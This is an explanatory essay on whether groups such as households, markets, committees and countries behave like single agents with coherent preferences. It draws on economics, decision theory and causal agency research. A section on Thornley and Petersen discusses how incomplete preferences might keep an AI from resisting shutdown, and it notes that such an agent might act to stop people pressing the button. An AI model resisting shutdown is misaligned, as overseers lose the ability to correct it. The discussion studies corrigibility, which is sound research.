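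That example depends on a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises, and such goods are rare. Jerison also shows that, for the price changes economists typically study, the disagreement must be small if people have fixed shares of income and buy more of every good as they get richer. It must also be small if the representative's preferences are homothetic, as they are in most macroeconomic models. He applies this to a well-known calculation by Robert Lucas, whose representative consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise growth from 3% to 6% a year. Jerison concludes that a conflict with the real consumers can't explain this surprisingly strong taste for growth.

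The representative consumer can be trusted if someone redistributes income, at every set of prices, to maximize a measure of everyone's welfare, which is roughly what economists have imagined families doing. Its preferences are then the same as that person's. But Jerison (2023) proves in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* that a group may buy exactly as a single consumer would even though no measure of welfare would justify how it distributes income.

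An AI that learned this consumer's preferences from sales records could therefore predict every purchase correctly and still be wrong about what people want. In the example with the doubled price, it would recommend the policy that leaves total income at 130, even though everyone it was trying to help would vote against that policy.

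## Couples who spend a shared budget

Couples are among the few groups whose choices economists have measured closely enough to test whether the group acts as a single utility maximizer. Government surveys record what thousands of households buy, and economists can compare couples with people who live alone, who have nobody to bargain with.

For a long time most economists assumed that a household has a single utility function, which they call the unitary model. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a family might reach a consensus about its priorities, and Gary Becker suggested in 1981 that one dominant member's preferences might prevail. Either way, the household would have a representative agent, like the one economists imagine for a whole market.

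### What a single utility function predicts

The unitary model makes two testable predictions. The first, income pooling, is that a household's purchases depend on its total income and not on which partner receives the money. The second, Slutsky symmetry, concerns how the household responds to prices.

Suppose Alice and Bob move in together and have £100 a week to spend. Coffee costs £1 a cup, cake £1 a slice and rent £1 a week per square metre. Alice's utility is ½ log coffee + ½ log space, and Bob's is ½ log cake + ½ log space. If they maximize a weighted sum of these utilities, they spend half their money on rent and divide the rest between coffee and cake in proportion to their weights. With equal weights, they buy 25 coffees and 25 slices of cake and rent 50 square metres.

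Now suppose rent rises by 10p per square metre, and somebody gives them an extra £5, just enough to keep buying what they bought before. They spend a quarter of their £105 on coffee, which buys 26.25 cups, 1.25 more than before. If coffee rises by 10p a cup instead, they need only £2.50 in compensation. They then spend half of their £102.50 on rent, which gets them 51.25 square metres, again 1.25 more than before.

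The two effects are equal because of Slutsky symmetry. If we compensate a utility maximizer for price rises, a small rise in the price of one good changes its purchases of a second good by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of the second changes its purchases of the first. This holds for every pair of goods, whatever the maximizer's tastes, because the least it must spend to reach a given level of utility rises with each price at a rate equal to the quantity of that good it buys. Both effects therefore measure how the two prices jointly affect this minimum cost, and the order in which we change the prices doesn't matter.

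### Weights that depend on prices

In papers published in 1988 and 1992, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a collective model, in which each partner has their own utility function. He assumed only that the partners reach Pareto-optimal, or efficient, outcomes. The couple then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's group does, but the weights can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects the partners' bargaining power.

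For instance, Alice may earn less than Bob, so higher rents make it harder for her to leave him and live alone. Suppose the rise in rent reduces her weight from 0.5 to 0.4. The couple now spends its £105 on 21 coffees, 31.5 slices of cake and the same flat it would have rented with equal weights. Alice gets 4 fewer coffees than before the rise, instead of 1.25 more. A rise in the price of coffee doesn't affect her prospects of living alone, so it still adds 1.25 square metres to the flat. Symmetry fails, although no other way of spending the £105 would be better for one partner and no worse for the other.

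The collective model puts a weaker condition on demand. Economists arrange the compensated effects in a square table called the Slutsky matrix, S, with a row for each good and a column for each price. In a unitary household the matrix is symmetric. In a collective household of two people,

S = Σ + uvᵀ

Here Σ is a symmetric matrix of the effects the prices would have if the weights stayed fixed. The list u gives the effect of Alice's weight on each purchase, and v gives the effect of each price on her weight. The effect of rent on coffee is −4, the sum of +1.25 from Σ and −5.25 from the change in Alice's weight.

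The second part has rank one (all its columns are multiples of a single column) because a change in Alice's weight alters the couple's purchases in the same proportions whichever price caused it. With three people there would be two independent weights, so the second part could have rank two. For couples, the condition rules out some patterns of demand only if the data distinguish at least five goods.

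Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived this condition and tested it on a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They estimated how purchases varied with prices and income, and rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They could not reject the weaker condition for couples.

Single people passed the symmetry test that couples failed, which makes it less likely that the couples' failure came from bad price data or from people not maximizing utility. But the surveys covered different households each time, so Browning and Chiappori couldn't follow a particular couple. They also had to assume a mathematical form for people's preferences, and a wrong assumption can make a test fail even if the theory is right.

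### Child benefit in Britain

Income pooling is hard to test because partners' incomes usually depend on their other choices. A woman who takes a better-paid job may spend more on clothes because she needs them for work, whichever partner controls the money. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a change in government policy.

In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly increased fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Using the national Family Expenditure Survey, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that families' spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's clothing. If families had pooled their income, moving a payment from father to mother would have made no difference to what they bought.

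However, besides changing the recipient, the reform gave parents cash instead of a tax reduction and changed the amount. According to UK Parliament's *family income* (1981), child support for a two-child family rose from 7.0% of average earnings in 1977 to 9.0% in 1979, then fell to 7.5% in 1980.

A more serious problem is that something else may have changed at the same time as the reform. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?: Further Evidence* (Hotchkiss, 2005) reproduced the original result but found that childless couples, whom the reform didn't affect, had also started to spend relatively more on women's clothing. A later analysis of a wider range of goods again found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, with no similar shift among childless married couples. I therefore put little weight on the clothing figures alone, though the wider evidence still counts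 against income pooling.

### Contradictions in Russian shopping records

Economists can use revealed-preference tests to look for contradictions in a household's purchases without assuming a mathematical form for its preferences. Alice and Bob's village contradicted itself when, at each of two harvests, it passed over a cheaper basket that it bought at the other harvest. Longer chains of purchases can also contradict each other. If there are no contradictions, some utility function fits all the household's purchases.

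Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied this method to a Russian survey that followed the same households from 1994 to 2003. They tested each household separately, using eight observations of its spending on 21 kinds of goods. All 108 single people passed the unitary test, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) failed it. Since the single people's preferences seemed stable, Cherchye and colleagues attributed the couples' contradictions to shifts in bargaining power. For seven of the couples, a single shift between the second and third observations could explain the contradictions.

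The same three economists had worked out a revealed-preference test of the collective model two years earlier, in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007). They showed that contradicting the model takes at least three goods and three observations. The test checks whether two people with consistent preferences, bargaining efficiently, could have made the household's purchases, and all 148 Russian couples passed.

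Cherchye and colleagues also simulated couples who spent the same budgets at random. On average, only 12.6% of these simulated couples failed the unitary test, so passing it is weak evidence that any particular couple has a single goal. The single people's results are more informative as a group. If single people spending at random would fail at about the same rate, the chance that all 108 would pass is less than one in a million.

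The researchers also tried a version of the collective model in which one partner controls a fixed share of the budget and the other controls the rest, but the partners can swap shares between observations.

| Partners' shares of the budget | Real couples who fail | Random couples who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (same as the unitary test) | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
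| 47% and 53% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 45% and 55% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 40% and 60% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 0% and 100% | 0% | 0.05% |

Twelve of the 31 failures disappear if the partners can swap between shares of 49.5% and 50.5%, so many of the contradictions must have been small. Real couples fail the unitary test more often than random ones, but they do better than random ones once the shares can move by a few percentage points. This is only weak evidence for the collective model, because nearly 98% of random couples also pass when the shares are 40% and 60%.

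Cherchye and colleagues instead emphasize that if all 148 couples spent at random, the 40–60 version would catch at least one of them 96% of the time. This shows that Russian couples as a group don't spend at random, which few people would have thought they did. It doesn't show that they bargain efficiently, because partners who waste money by quarrelling may not spend at random either.

The researchers also tried a stricter test, in which the shares could change only at points where a couple's purchases had contradicted the unitary model. This test rejected between 10% and 13% of random couples, and only nine real couples failed the 40–60 version. But 117 of the real couples had no contradictions, so for them the stricter test was the same as the unitary test, which they had already passed. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the couples whose purchases did contradict the unitary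 model.

Some households seem to waste resources. Christopher Udry found in 1994 that households in Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, other things being equal. If he is right, they could have grown more by moving some labour or fertilizer from the men's plots to the women's. The collective model would not fit such a household, however its weights changed.

### Whether partners keep to a bargain

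Economists say a couple has full commitment if it agrees on its weights once and keeps them for life. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) describes a 2019 study by Jeremy Lise and Ken Yamada, who followed Japanese households over many years and found that the weights change, contrary to full commitment. *Commitment in intertemporal household consumption*, a revealed-preference study, also supports limited commitment, to a degree that varies between households.

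In contrast, *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) allows for mistakes in the recorded data and fails to reject a model in which the weights stay constant. The couples may have kept the same weights, or the errors may have been large enough to hide changes.

A couple may not stick to its plans even if each partner's preferences are consistent and the weights on them stay constant. Suppose Alice values all years equally, while Bob halves the value of a holiday for each year he has to wait. They can take a holiday next year that is worth 10 to each of them, or a better one the year after that is worth 13. With equal weights, the first has an average value of 7.5 today and the second has 8.125, so they plan to wait for the better holiday. A year later, the first is worth 10 and the second only 9.75, so they change their minds.

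The collective model doesn't explain where the weights come from. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) treats them as the result of a "black box bargaining process". In *It's complicated* (2026), which compares the preferences of single people and couples, the weights depend on both partners' tastes. Alice could then lose influence because she found a partner with different tastes, even if her own tastes and income stayed the same. Predicting what a couple will buy therefore requires knowing what gives each partner power as well as what each wants.

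A couple can therefore waste nothing in any given week and still have no fixed goal, because its weights move with the partners' power. Over a longer period, these shifts leave both partners worse off. Suppose prices return to their original level, and Alice's weight alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. She gets 20 coffees one week and 30 the next, which is only as good for her as a steady 24.5, and Bob loses just as much on his cake. Both would prefer to fix their weights at 0.5, which would give Alice 25 coffees every week and the couple a stable goal. But Alice would have to give up five coffees in the weeks when she has more power, and she may not trust Bob to give up cake when he has more.

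## A committee in which every member has a veto

Alice and Bob might stop their weights from drifting by agreeing that neither will change the household budget unless both approve. Ann's veto was enough to stop her committee from cycling through the plans. If Ben and Carol had vetoes too, the committee would keep whichever plan it started with, whether A, B or C, because every change makes at least one member worse off.

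Arrow's theorem does not apply to such a committee, because the committee leaves some options unranked. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that if rankings may be incomplete, only oligarchies like this one meet Arrow's other conditions. Whether the committee has a goal depends partly on whether the members will keep their vetoes.

### Keeping what it has

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* starts with an agent that prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to a pizza with only one of them, and prefers either topping alone to plain cheese. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap. Nobody can money-pump it, because it only trades for a pizza it prefers to the one it has.

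Wentworth draws the pizzas as dots, with arrows showing which trades the agent would accept. The agent prefers pizza B to pizza A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. No path returns to its starting point, so we can number the pizzas in an order where every arrow leads to a higher number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and both toppings 3. But a higher number doesn't always mean that the agent prefers that pizza. The agent doesn't prefer either mushroom or pepperoni to the other, so we could just as well have swapped the 1 and the 2.

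Wentworth solves this by using more than one number. Suppose a committee of two owns the pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. Cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1). If the committee accepts a trade only when neither score falls, it makes the same choices as the agent.

The smallest number of members that can reproduce an agent's preferences is the order dimension of those preferences. Here it is two. If there were three toppings, and the agent would trade its pizza only for one with all the same toppings and at least one more, the order dimension would be three. The preferences of an agent with an ordinary utility function have an order dimension of one.

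Wentworth's main claim is that a committee requiring unanimity can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. If the agent doesn't rank two options, no chain of preferences connects them, so we can add a preference in either direction without creating a cycle. We can therefore make two complete rankings that respect the agent's preferences, each putting a different one of the two options higher. We appoint a member with each ranking, and do the same for every unranked pair. All the members share the agent's preferences, and on every unranked pair somebody vetoes a trade in either direction. This method usually produces more members than necessary. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

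The claim relies on counting a chain of accepted trades as a preference for the last item over the first. An agent might trade cheese for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni, but refuse to trade cheese directly for pepperoni. Its choices contain no cycle, but a committee in which every member has a veto would not make them. If every member approves of both steps, every member also approves of the direct trade.

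### Hidden states and human minds

Wentworth uses the same method for systems whose choices depend on their past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly between them and so has no preference between them. A committee can represent the resulting preferences, just as it can represent a market's preferences once the state includes who owns what.

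The theorem is informative only if we limit what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the number of swaps the ticket buyer in the money pump has already made, the buyer never returns to the same state. The buyer's preferences then contain no cycle, and a committee of one could represent them.

Wentworth suggests that human beings behave roughly like committees of utility maximizers, since what people choose often depends on what they chose before. If a future AI scanned all the connections in a person's brain and calculated the preferences they contain, he would bet on it finding several optimizers that negotiate with one another rather than a single one. A reader objected that these subagents might settle many decisions by majority, and that unanimity sounds more like an unusually unified mind. Another replied that for any given decision we can ignore the subagents too weak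 to block it. That may be right, but to predict a decision we would have to know which subagents were strong enough to block it.

The theorem can't show that the subagents exist. An agent may leave two options unranked because it hasn't finished thinking about them, and several different committees can produce the same choices. Evidence that a mind consists of negotiating parts would have to come from examining how the mind works internally.

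### Gambles that nobody vetoes

In 2019, Wentworth did not try to extend his theorem to uncertain choices. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the usual approach is to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and value gambles at their expected utilities. The paper describes a consumer who would gladly gain an apple and an orange, but has no preference either way about giving up two oranges for four apples.

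A committee of two could behave like this consumer. Suppose one member values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1, and the other values an apple at 1 and an orange at 3. Giving up two oranges for four apples is worth +10 to the apple lover and −2 to the orange lover, who vetoes it. The apple lover vetoes the reverse trade, two apples for four oranges. But if somebody offers to toss a coin to decide which trade to make, each member expects a gain of 4, so the committee accepts the gamble even though it would refuse either trade on its own.

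### The pizza contract

In 2023 Wentworth withdrew part of his earlier argument. Soares had convinced him that a group with incomplete preferences passes up gains that it could get by completing them, and he and David Lorell set out the reasoning with another pizza. John and David have to share it. John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. They agree only that pepperoni is better than mushroom, and one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and something else. (In the full example, both also like sausage best and plain cheese least.)

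No utility function fits these preferences. If unranked options had equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would also be equal. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

In a simplified version, the committee starts with either a mushroom or an anchovy pizza, at even odds. Somebody then offers to replace it with pepperoni or anchovy, again at even odds. This gives four equally likely cases.

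| They have | Someone offers | Result with both vetoes | Result if each gives up one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |

With both vetoes, they end up with mushroom or pepperoni a quarter of the time each, and anchovy half the time. Before they know which case they are in, John could agree not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David agrees not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. They then get pepperoni or anchovy, each half the time. The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and a quarter chance of mushroom has become a quarter chance of pepperoni, so both men are better off however strong their preferences are. As a pair, they now rank the toppings pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, which differs from each man's own ranking.

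The exchange is less attractive to David if pepperoni offers are more common. Suppose three-quarters of the offers are for pepperoni. If both men give up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy falls from a half to a quarter, and David may well refuse. But they can use a random number when they sign, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one-third. The chance of anchovy then stays at a half, the chance of mushroom falls from one-eighth to zero, and the chance of pepperoni rises by one-eighth.

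Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever a group prefers Y to X and can't rank a third option, Z, against either. The members agree to accept Z in place of X with some probability, and Y in place of Z with some other probability. The first change makes Z more likely and the second makes it less likely. Since both effects vary smoothly, the members can balance them so that Z stays as likely as before while Y becomes more likely and X less likely. If they keep signing contracts until no such trio remains, any options still unranked fall into sets that we can treat as ties, and a utility function fits the group's preferences.

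A market of such traders would have a representative agent after all. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists to explain why, if a market has no representative agent, nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. One possible answer is that arranging the contracts costs more than they are worth.

### What the contract needs

John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If nearby vegetarians are eager to give sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should want a mushroom pizza to trade, even though neither likes mushrooms much. But the veto rule never lets them accept a pizza they like less in order to get a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd, but think it can be realistic if a designer, evolution or an AI's training process fixes the preferences in advance. Otherwise,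 each member should value a pizza partly for what it can be traded for, and the contract has to allow for changes in that value.

John and David also need similar beliefs about future offers. If John expects constant offers of anchovy, he will want a lot in return for giving up his veto. They could perhaps bet on their disagreement, like the parties in Critch's merger. But if they both know that nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return.

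Enforcing the contract is harder. It benefits John on average, but when he and David have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers anchovy, John would do better to break it. David has the same temptation when they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni.

One commenter doubted that contracts would always be signed even if they were free, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidizes it. If John exaggerates his dislike of anchovy and David exaggerates his dislike of pepperoni, they may never sign a contract.

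Another commenter imagined the two men dying on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for one. Neither would agree to let the other take it, and the commenter thought that one might kill the other. The group would then reach a definite outcome, but that outcome would be little evidence of a shared goal.

### Soares on side payments

Soares's original argument was about the market of peppers and mushrooms. Suppose somebody offers Alice and Bob two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could then give one to Bob, and each would have one more pepper than they started with.

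Wentworth had used this example to show that a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares answers that people who really want peppers would find a way to get them. He thinks sufficiently clever traders could cooperate even if side payments were impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob will face one of two deals, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, and in the other, the reverse happens. They can agree in advance to accept whichever deal comes, which makes each of them far richer on average.

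This second case requires the unlucky trader to keep a promise that now leaves them slightly worse off. Soares expects highly capable agents to do so because they would use a better decision theory than the one in economics textbooks. If he is wrong, they would need an enforceable contract.

Soares also concedes that the members' utility functions alone aren't enough to determine how the group should share its gains, since their scales are arbitrary. We need to know what each member considers fair. He hopes there are natural standards, such as giving each side a utility halfway between those of its best and worst deals. That standard, like Nash's bargaining solution, doesn't depend on the scales, but neither do some others. Alice and Bob get nothing, however clever they are, if Bob insists on one and a half of the two extra peppers and Alice won't give him more than one.

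Wentworth accepted much of this argument for very capable traders, but pointed out that it doesn't mean the pancreas and the thalamus will start making side payments to each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. So they disagree less about present-day markets than about whether studying them will teach us much about advanced AI.

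### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI safer. To let people shut it down, an AI shouldn't use resources to stop them from pressing the shutdown button or to get them to press it. Thornley would like the AI to leave shutdown at one time unranked against shutdown at another, so that adding a small bonus to one wouldn't make the AI prefer it. If the AI were indifferent between the two, even a small bonus would create a preference. The plan would fail if capable agents always completed their preferences.

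In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley points out that money-pump arguments, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, make substantive assumptions that may be false.

He made a similar reply to the pizza contract, which he thinks defeats only a short-sighted way of using vetoes. He suggests another rule, Caprice, which says that an agent should never make a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on one. It can choose arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose an agent with John and David's joint preferences has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better on both utility functions. The agent can stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them.

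Wentworth objected that a real agent seldom knows which offers are coming. Thornley answered that it can compare gambles instead. Suppose an agent that trades its mushroom for anchovy has only an even chance of then being offered pepperoni for the anchovy. The agent may be unable to rank that gamble against keeping the mushroom, and then neither choice is a mistake. A commenter was not convinced, since the gamble ends either in pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or in anchovy, which isn't worse.

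Thornley replied that this reasoning leads to cycles. Suppose an agent can't rank any mushroom pizza against any anchovy pizza, but always prefers the larger of two pizzas of the same kind. A coin toss decides what it gets.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium mushroom | medium mushroom |
| 2 | small mushroom | large anchovy |
| 3 | medium anchovy | medium anchovy |
| 4 | small anchovy | large mushroom |

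Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the coin lands heads, and the agent can't rank them if it lands tails. By the commenter's reasoning, the agent should prefer gamble 1 to 2, but also 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson counts a loss as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knew in advance what decisions it would face. Thornley similarly argues that an agent that foresees the offers can avoid the loss by following Caprice, while one that doesn't foresee them never finds out what it missed and so has no reason to change. He grants that a designer with more foresight than the agent might complete its preferences, and that an agent may have no reason to resist this.

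The pizza contract improves the odds without improving the result in every case. In two of the four cases, it replaces one pizza with another that the pair can't rank against it. On one side of a more recent dispute, an agent may turn down such a contract, because doing so never leaves it with a pizza it likes less. Francis and Gustafsson argue instead, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, that an agent must prefer the gamble with better overall chances. If they are right, even a single agent with these preferences should want the contract. John and David don't need to settle this question, because each maximizes his own expected utility and gains from signing.

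### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen gave the reply to Wentworth and Lorell a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His decision rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option it likes less than some other, and then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to whole plans. At each step, the agent takes the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that none of the others beat earlier.

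He proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, if it works backwards from the possible endings. The agent's preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. The rule never makes the agent choose something it likes less.

Petersen also asks whether a long series of choices would gradually force the agent to complete its preferences. He argues that this can't happen if the agent has considered every possible series of choices from the start. If it meets options it had never thought of, it may lose some of its freedom to choose, but he proves that this loss is limited. If the agent can't rank mushroom pizzas against anchovy ones, there will always be at least one pizza of each kind that it can choose freely between.

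Wentworth objected that the agent completes its preferences at the beginning instead. For example, suppose a single agent with John and David's joint pizza preferences must decide in advance which swaps it will accept. It will certainly accept the swap from mushroom to pepperoni. It won't refuse both of the other swaps, because accepting both gives better odds on either man's utility function. That leaves three plans. The agent can accept both swaps, which fits the ranking pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. It can accept only the swap from mushroom to anchovy, which fits David's ranking, or only the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which fits John's. Whichever plan it picks, it will behave as if it had a complete ranking.

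Petersen replied that the agent still doesn't prefer the plan it picked, and might pick another if it faced the same choice again. He thinks what matters for a shutdown button is that the agent doesn't mind which permitted outcome it gets, and so has no reason to push for one of them. Wentworth cared more about what the agent would do after choosing. If it had settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might then act to stop people from pressing it. Thornley's proposal contains further conditions meant to prevent this, but Petersen had not yet worked out how they would combine with his own rule.

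These replies help a committee much less than they help a single agent. If John and David follow Caprice, John has to give up the mushroom pizza, even though David may then refuse to give up the anchovy. A single agent can accept either outcome, but John likes anchovy least, so he will use his veto unless David has made a binding promise to give it up, which means they need the contract again. Petersen himself distinguished between a single agent with incomplete preferences and a group made of subagents, and called collusion between the subagents "the major initial hurdle" for the second approach.

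### Whether intelligence supplies a goal

More intelligent members would notice more of the gains that their vetoes block and design better contracts to capture those gains. I therefore expect a group of very capable AIs that could inspect one another's code and enforce agreements to behave much more like a single agent than a human committee does. But the members couldn't work out what is fair through intelligence alone, and they would also be better at bluffing. The group could fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or reach an agreement that covers only the decisions its members foresaw.

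Even if the members reached a complete agreement, an observer couldn't work out the group's goal from their preferences. John and David could have ended up with any of three rankings, depending on how they bargained. The observer would need to read the contract and know the result of any random draw.

An outsider might also complete a group's preferences by mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of training AI on human judgments, in which people must pick one of two alternatives and can't call them incomparable. An AI trained on such forced choices might learn that John and David prefer mushroom to anchovy when they have no shared view. The paper concludes that an AI assistant faced with competing utilities has to give up completeness.

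Acquiring a goal doesn't necessarily make a group friendlier, either. Suppose two companies own a power station, and each has a veto over what it burns. A dirtier fuel would save one company £100,000 a year, but the other vetoes it because complaints about smoke would cost it £10,000. The station stays clean unless the companies can make side payments. If they can, the first company offers the second £50,000 to accept the dirtier fuel, which leaves both better off but exposes the neighbours to smoke. If the station had already been burning the dirtier fuel, the first company could have vetoed a change to the cleaner one. The vetoes therefore protect the neighbours only if the station starts out clean and the company that objects doesn't sell its consent.

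## Countries modelled as single agents under three voting rules

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent to the extent that treating it as pursuing a goal predicts how it responds when things change. Suppose an inspector can't read the contract between the two companies that own the power station. She can still change something, such as the price of the dirtier fuel, and watch what the station burns. If it responds as a single company with a particular goal would, she can use that goal to predict its response to other changes.

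One worry is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a similar possibility, with fully automated corporations as its example.

The definition depends on how a system responds to change, because a system can fit a goal by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering Agents*, 2022) give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, so they don't count it as an agent. For them, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat on its own fails this test, since it would keep switching on a heater that somebody had rewired to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers pass if we treat them as one system, because the designers would have built the thermostat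 differently.

### Causal abstraction and non-trivial agents

Jørgensen and colleagues compare two causal models of the same system. The detailed model contains every member of the group, and the simple one has a single decision-maker in their place. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if two ways of making a prediction always agree. We can make a change in the detailed model, work out what the members do, and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. Or we can translate the change first and work out what the single decision-maker does. In symbols,

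P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

Here V is the state of the detailed model, V* is the state of the simple one, τ translates states and ω translates changes. The equation must hold for every change that ω can translate, and when nothing changes.

To describe what its decision-maker would do, the simple model also needs a rationality relation, which specifies which policies count as rational for a given utility function in any set of circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, under which a policy is rational if no other policy would give a higher expected utility while everyone else's stays the same. Part of a model is an agent relative to a utility function if its policy is rational in all circumstances.

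This makes everything an agent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any policy. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two sets of circumstances, which rules out the rock. But this condition still admits a system that changes its behaviour for no reason, so we must also limit the utility functions we allow.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members never change their policies and the simple model keeps all the information they act on. For example, if none of ten thermostats adjusts when the heater is rewired, the system they form doesn't adjust either.

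Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between a café and a restaurant without consulting each other. Meeting at the café is worth 1 to both, meeting at the restaurant is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. A single agent who controlled both would choose the restaurant. But if Bob is going to the café, Alice's best response is to go there too, so they may keep meeting at the café. If each instead assumed that the other would adapt, both would go to the restaurant, and they would count as one agent. So whether this pair has a collective goal depends on how its members reason, even though they want the same thing.

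### An actor and a critic

Conversely, a system can have a goal that none of its parts has. Many AI systems that learn by trial and error consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is true, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate the prediction is, so neither part maximizes reward.

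Suppose the first of two actions brings a reward 80% of the time and the second 30%. The critic predicts 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor takes the first action. If an engineer swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's predictions become 0.3 and 0.8, and the actor switches to the second. A single agent that maximized reward would make the same choices as the actor, both before and after the swap.

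The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a problem for a method of reading a system's incentives from a causal diagram. One reasonable-looking diagram showed only the critic as an agent and implied that the system had no incentive to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct detailed diagram contains two agents, and that a coarser diagram with one agent is also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarser diagram is a valid causal abstraction, with reward as the agent's utility.

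The proof assumes that the critic has already learned how much reward each action brings. If the critic still overrates an action, the system will follow that mistaken estimate instead of the actual reward.

### Three ways to vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

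U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from the first units of pollution, b how quickly those gains run out, and d how much the world's pollution harms the citizen. All three vary from person to person. The researchers then intervened on citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might.

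A country of three citizens shows how the voting rules differ. Suppose we ignore other countries and set b to 1 for everyone, so that each citizen's favourite level is half their a. Ann's a is 2, Ben's is 4 and Carol's is 12. A campaign then reduces Carol's to 6.

| Rule | Pollution before the campaign | Pollution after it |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 3 | 2 |
| Median voting | 2 | 2 |
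| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Each citizen pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Before the campaign, Ann and Ben would have chosen a level of 1.5 without Carol, for a total utility of 4.5. With Carol, the level is 3 and their total is 0, so she pays 4.5. If she exaggerated her preferences to raise the level to 4, she would gain 5 but pay 8 more, so she does best by reporting honestly.

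Under median voting, everyone names a level and the country adopts the middle one, which is Ben's. Under random dictatorship, the country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

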